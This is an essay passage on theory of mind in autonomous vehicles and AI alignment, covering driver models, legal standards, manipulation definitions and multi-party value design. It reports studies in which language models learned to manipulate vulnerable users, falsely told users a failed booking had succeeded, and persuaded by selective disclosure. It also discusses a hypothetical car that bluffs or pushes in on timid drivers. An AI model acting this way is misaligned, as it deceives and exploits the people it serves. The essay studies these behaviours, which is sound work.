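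Schumann and colleagues tested the model in three situations. In the first, a vehicle in front brakes suddenly, and they compared the model's braking with results from earlier simulator and road studies. In the second, an oncoming vehicle cuts across the driver's path, as in a British simulator study. They adjusted the model by hand to fit the human data in these two cases. In the third, from a Canadian study, a vehicle turns out of a side road without giving way. This case is the best evidence because they left the model's settings unchanged for it. They report that the model closely reproduced when people responded, whether they braked or swerved, and how they carried out the manoeuvre.

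The model contains very little theory of mind. It includes expectations about norms, but it does not attribute beliefs to the other driver, and its forecast of the other vehicle does not change in response to its own actions. If such a model can reproduce how people avoid collisions, people may not need to think much about one another's minds in the last seconds before a crash. This supports sceptics about mind-reading, but only for emergencies, when there is no time to negotiate.

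The Reference Driver can show that a car braked too late or should have swerved. Four of the seven researchers worked at Waymo, so the company helped design a test of its own cars, but it has released the research code for others to examine. A greater limitation is that all three published tests begin with another vehicle doing something sudden. They therefore don't show whether the model can also represent how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids conflicts, as Waymo says it can. This is plausible, because an earlier version dealt with uncertainty about what lies out of sight. In the Santa Monica case, the model would have to predict how fast a careful driver passes a queue of cars outside a school before any child appears.

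### What the law expects a driver to foresee

Waymo describes the Reference Driver as "careful and competent". Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 likewise calls for safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The Act does not list what such drivers foresee, but Britain's older law on careless driving takes into account circumstances a driver could be expected to be aware of, as well as those she knew about. Someone driving past a school at half past eight in the morning could therefore be at fault even if she braked the instant a child appeared.

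California's basic speed law has a similar effect without using the phrase. It forbids driving faster than is reasonable for the visibility and traffic, even below the posted limit. Technical standards can be narrower. The United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping includes a model of a competent and careful driver who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk from a car cutting in and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and an automated car can pass that comparison by reacting quickly.

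The broader legal tests require anticipation, but it need not come from a theory of mind. A car could meet them at Santa Monica with a rule to drive at 10 mph past queues near schools at drop-off time. But somebody has to think of each such rule in advance. A car that could infer that excited children tend not to look for traffic might also slow down for a parked ice-cream van without a separate rule.

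## Understanding people and serving their interests

A driverless car could predict everyone around it perfectly and still treat them badly. A planner like Sadigh's would make a different plan from the same predictions if it had a different reward function. Similarly, knowing that a man is afraid of stairs is as useful to a burglar upstairs as to a carer who offers him an arm.

*Belief Without Behavior* (2026) builds this point into a test of vision-language models. One player signals to another without words, and may or may not consider what the other will infer. By design, a player that considers this gives clear signals when the two cooperate and misleading ones when they compete. A player that ignores the other's beliefs cannot deceive anyone, and walks straight to the box with the reward even when competing.

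### A car that pushes in on timid drivers

In the merge described earlier, waiting carried a penalty of 3 and a crash 100. Suppose half of all drivers are timid and yield 99% of the time when a car noses into their lane, while the other half are bold and yield 90% of the time. If the car cannot tell them apart, the chance that a driver yields is 94.5% and nosing in has an expected penalty of 5.5, so the car waits for everyone. If it can, the expected penalty is 1 with a timid driver and 10 with a bold one, so it waits for bold drivers and pushes in front of timid ones.

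This car takes advantage of timid drivers because it models them better and its reward function leaves out what they want, not because anyone programmed it to. A courtesy term like the one Sun and colleagues propose would make the car wait for them too, if the term were weighted heavily enough.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found similar behaviour in a language model trained on approval from simulated users. Some users treated the model as a therapist and discussed temptations such as drugs. Even when only 2% of these users were gullible or dependent enough to reward encouragement to give in, the model learned to encourage them and gave the others sound advice. In another setting, it learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through.

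The vulnerable users were easy to spot because the researchers had written hints about their character into their background descriptions. Real people give fewer clues, but the result still shows how averages can hide this kind of harm. The manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxic language than they had before training. Similarly, a car that cut in only on timid drivers might look courteous on average.

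### When influence becomes manipulation or coercion

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find that definitions of manipulation draw on four ideas:

- **Incentive:** changing what a person does, believes or wants increases the system's reward in training.
- **Intent:** the system behaves as if it were reasoning or planning about how its influence will serve its objective.
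- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
- **Harm:** she ends up worse off than she would otherwise have been.

The pushy car has an incentive because it gains time when she brakes. If it uses nested planning, it also has intent in this sense, because it chooses its plan for the response it expects from her. Intent is harder to judge in a car that picked up the habit by trial and error. One approach Carroll and colleagues discuss is to ask whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. If timid drivers stopped yielding and the car then stopped pushing in, that would be evidence of intent. Harm, like courtesy, depends on what the car is compared with. The driver loses a second or two compared with meeting a car that waits, but nothing compared with a human driver who would have cut in anyway.

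She can see the car entering her lane, but not that it chose her because she seemed timid. Carroll and colleagues argue that influence a person knows about is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they do not. On that view, the push into her lane is coercion, and only the choice of target is covert.

They also cite a narrower definition from Wood, under which coercion means leaving someone only one acceptable option. A car that edges 30 centimetres over the line and stops leaves the driver two acceptable options, letting it in or carrying on past. Once it is so far over that she would hit it by carrying on, she has to brake. The car could calculate that point from her speed and stopping distance, without knowing anything about her temperament.

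But this definition is too broad. A car that enters a junction on a green light also leaves crossing drivers with one acceptable option, and nobody would call that coercion, because the car has the right of way. So whether the merging car coerces her depends partly on who had a right to the space, which no one can determine from a model of her mind.

A bluff is easier to classify. If the car starts to move over without intending to merge, so that she brakes and opens a larger gap for later, it is trying to give her a false belief. Carroll and colleagues count such deception as a kind of manipulation.

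Some definitions of manipulation would not cover the pushy car. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective that is hidden from them, and this car's objective, getting in front, is obvious. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) warns against tying manipulation so closely to covertness, because a guilt trip can work without being hidden. An evaluator must also decide whether to count attempts or effects. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which covers nine studies with 10,101 participants, measures how often a model uses manipulative cues separately from how far people's beliefs or behaviour change. For the car, the equivalents would be how often it pushes in on timid drivers and how often they brake.

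### Whether better understanding helps on balance

*LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) considers how theory of mind in language models could help or harm their users. A model that infers intentions could work out whether someone asking for help with a tax return wants an adviser, a completed form or a lesson in how tax works. It could also pitch its explanation at the right level. But a model that infers intentions wrongly might take grumbling about a boss for a request to send a resignation email. Accurate inferences can also cause harm. For example, a model that can infer which answers will please a voter may reinforce her biases, although she wants in the long run to choose the best candidate.

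Street also reviews evidence that theory of mind gives both playground bullies and machines a competitive advantage. Simulated negotiators score higher when they can reason more steps deep about an opponent, up to a limit. Thoughts and feelings pass quickly, so even a system meant to help people may soon be misaligned again after aligning itself with them. Street's paper surveys possibilities and reports no experiments of its own.

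A more hopeful argument is that better theory of mind would do more good than harm, because manipulation is easier to resist than to carry out. A target only has to recognise hostile intentions and break off contact, whereas a manipulator has to keep up a deception and adapt it to each reply. Better theory of mind might also make rewards easier to specify, since a machine that understood the reasons for people's preferences would need fewer instructions.

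The claim about defence assumes that manipulation requires a detailed, up-to-date model of the target. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game in which this assumption is true. A persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The target is missing four facts about the proposals. Learning two of them would lead it to choose the persuader's proposal, but learning all four would lead it to choose a different one. The persuader must therefore find out what the target knows and values, and then tell it only part of the truth. The first target was a program that answered questions honestly, volunteered nothing and ignored rhetoric. People beat OpenAI's o1-preview model when the persuader had to discover what the program knew and wanted. When the researchers supplied that information,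 the model won 78% of games and people won 22%.

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with a newer model, o3, and then replaced the program with people. The table shows how often each persuader succeeded.

| Target | Persuader must discover what the target knows and wants | Persuader is told |
|---|---|---|
| Program | o3 6%, people 29% | o3 65%, people 22% |
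| People given values to act on | o3 51%, people 34% | o3 66%, people 35% |
| People with their own values | o3 43%, people 37% | o3 94%, people 54% |

With human targets, the differences in the middle column were not statistically significant, but o3 was clearly no longer failing. Its questions had not improved. In the second experiment it asked about the target's mind 0.4 times per game, compared with 1.6 for human persuaders, and disclosed more than twice as many facts as they did. People also volunteered information that the program had withheld. Persuading them evidently did not require the careful modelling that an attacker would need according to the hopeful argument.

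When told what was in the target's mind, o3 still had a large advantage over human persuaders, which matters for any machine that keeps records of the people it deals with. However, the 94% figure comes from only 18 games. Current models may also be better at finding things out for themselves, since o3 dates from April 2025. The persuasion was not all harmful, since some human targets ended up with a better option than the program would have chosen.

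Han, Liu and You (2025) tested in *ToMAP* whether theory of mind helps a persuader. They trained two small language models to argue with other models, then added one component that anticipates objections and another that estimates how far the target model agrees with each. On average, the additions raised the shift in the target's agreement from 14.6 to 17.5 percentage points for one persuader and from 21.8 to 24.4 for the other, although the first persuader did worse with them against one of its three targets. *Understanding Large Language Models* similarly reports that GPT-4 could carry out deceptive strategies that an older GPT-3 model failed to carry out even in simple scenarios, though it is unclear whether size, memorised examples or training made the difference.

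Work on defence is at an earlier stage. *AVCORP* (2026) pairs examples of deceptive tactics with reasoning about who believes what, to train detectors, and notes that language models lack robust defences against manipulative cues. None of these experiments gives attacker and defender the same improvement and measures who gains more, so the claim that defenders gain more remains a conjecture. Even if it were true, it would do little to help the timid driver, because she has nothing comparable to the car's model of her that would let her detect its deception.

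The argument about specifying rewards is stronger. A machine that knows why someone prefers a quiet route can apply that preference in a new city, and can drop it when she is late for a train. But the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained also learned what its users would reward, and because its objective was their approval, this knowledge only made it better at getting approval. If a machine's objective is already to serve someone, understanding her can help it work out how. A machine with a different objective can also use its knowledge of why she holds a preference to change that preference.

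### Several people to serve

An assistance game has one person whose reward the robot shares. A car has a passenger who wants to arrive, an owner who may want more trips and less wear, and pedestrians and other drivers who want it out of their way. The obvious extension is to add up what they all want. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, trace the theoretical case for this to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If everyone's preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality, the machine's do too, and the machine prefers whatever everybody prefers, then its utility must have the form

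U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x),

where Uᵢ(x) is the value of outcome x to person i and wᵢ is that person's weight.

Suppose that driving on at a crossing benefits the passenger by 2 and harms each of three waiting pedestrians by 1. With equal weights the total is 2 − 3 = −1, so the car stops. If the passenger counts double, the total is 4 − 3 = 1, so the car drives on. A perfect theory of mind might supply the individual benefits and harms, but not the weights. Tan and colleagues doubt that even the benefits and harms can be securely put on one scale, because comparing one person's gain with another's loss needs its own moral justification. They also doubt that any developer would build an impartial machine, given the commercial pressures. Car companies have a reason to favor their paying passengers over pedestrians.

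In *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, Street suggests that a model with theory of mind could arbitrate between people. But Street also points out that anyone who would have done better by looking after their own interests will be dissatisfied, and that an arbitration is hard to assess if it is based on mental states that nobody expressed.

### Conflict-sensitive design

Instead of adding everything up, designers can look for the situations in which values collide and decide in advance what the car should do. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) calls this conflict-sensitive design and illustrates it with a dog that runs into a quiet suburban road. The car brakes hard but cannot stop in time. If the road has a solid centre line, its options compare roughly as follows:

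| Option | People's safety | Law | Courtesy | Property | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep straight | Safest | Stays on its own side | Nobody has to move | Little damage | Probably injured |
| Swerve into the oncoming lane | Risk of a head-on crash | Crosses the line | Oncoming car must make room | Perhaps two damaged cars | Spared |
| Steer into the barrier | Some risk to the passenger | Stays on its own side | Nobody has to move | Certain damage | Spared |

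AIhub describes the last two options as risking only material damage, which understates the danger of swerving, since a head-on crash can kill people. Still, no option is best in every column. This is close to the formal definition of conflict that *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) adopts, in which an agent faces a conflict when, given its beliefs, no strategy satisfies its goals better than all the others.

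Ranking the values resolves the conflict, but perhaps not as the car's designers would like. If people's safety always comes first, the car must hit the dog to spare its passenger even a one-in-a-million risk of injury. If the designers program it to ignore risks that small, it can scrape along the barrier at low speed and save the dog. The designers therefore have to choose a risk threshold as well as a ranking.

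The definition refers to beliefs because some conflicts exist only in the car's model of the situation. If the oncoming driver has seen the dog and is already pulling over, the swerve may be safe, and a car that could recognise this would have another option. A car can also fail to detect a real conflict. Rakow and colleagues describe a car that overtakes cyclists closely and legally but cannot detect that this frightens them. Its designers can enable it to detect discomfort, forbid close overtaking, or give less weight to saving time.

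Rakow and colleagues recommend finding such cases by starting with rough assumptions about what people value, simulating encounters to see where those values conflict, and showing the results to the people affected. The designers then specify the conditions under which the car may resolve a conflict by itself. In one example, a car on a motorway may trade off emissions, journey time and smooth traffic on its own. The driver accepts a journey up to 20% longer, and the car has to ask the driver if it becomes 85% confident that the journey will exceed this limit.

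A car can ask people about journey times, but it has no time to ask about the dog. Rakow and colleagues include a fallback manoeuvre for when no answer comes, and in emergencies the car would in effect always use it. They have not tested their design on the road, and they leave open how often a car may disregard a value before it counts as misaligned. They suggest, among other options, a quota, such as putting the environment ahead of efficiency for more than half the distance driven. A car could meet a similar quota for courtesy by giving way at most merges, even if every driver it failed to give way to was timid.

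### Agreed norms instead of preferences

Tan and colleagues argue for aligning a machine with standards that suit its social role and that the people affected have negotiated, instead of with everyone's preferences. For a self-driving car, these standards include the rules of the road. People who want different things can often agree on a rule, and following a limited set of rules takes less computation than inferring what everybody wants. Where people haven't agreed on a rule, the machine could follow the one they would have agreed on, as in the virtual bargaining that Chater and colleagues propose for drivers.

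This avoids having to weigh the passenger's two points against the pedestrians' three. If pedestrians have priority at the crossing, the car stops, however much its passenger would pay to go. It also explains what is wrong with the pushy car better than a sum of preferences does. A passenger in a great hurry might gain more than a timid driver loses, but the driver could reasonably reject a rule that let cars take her space because she is timid.

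Even with norms, robots still need to understand people. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), the psychologist Bertram Malle argues that robots need both a theory of mind and a system of norms. People know thousands of norms and when one overrides another. Malle asks whether a self-driving car should stop its drunk owner from taking the wheel to get a child to hospital. To judge whether this is an exception to the clear rule against drunk driving, the car needs to know what the owner is trying to do and whether the emergency is real. Even to follow an ordinary rule, such as giving way to someone who wants to cross, the car must distinguish her from someone waiting for a friend. Tan and colleagues accept much of this. They expect an assistant to need a model of human decision-making as its "theory-of-mind", and to learn each user's preferences as well as the norms of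 good assistance.

Malle says a robot should learn the norms of its community. That works better in a care home than on a street, where cyclists and drivers may disagree about how much space a car should leave a bicycle. Someone has to settle the disagreement, and being able to predict what each side thinks doesn't give a vehicle the authority to do so.

How much a car must understand about people also depends on how they write its rules. A car needs to recognise fear to follow a rule against frightening cyclists, but it needs only a distance sensor to follow a rule to leave them 1.5 metres, because the people who wrote that rule have already judged how much space cyclists need. The distance rule is easier to check, but it will sometimes be wrong, for instance when spray from a wet road reaches further than 1.5 metres.

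A rule can also limit how a car uses its understanding of drivers. Suppose regulators forbid a car to assume that any driver is more likely to yield than average. In the merge, the car must then cap its estimate of the chance that a timid driver yields at 94.5%. The expected penalty for pushing in is then 5.5, so the car waits. It may still use what it knows about the driver to leave a wider gap.
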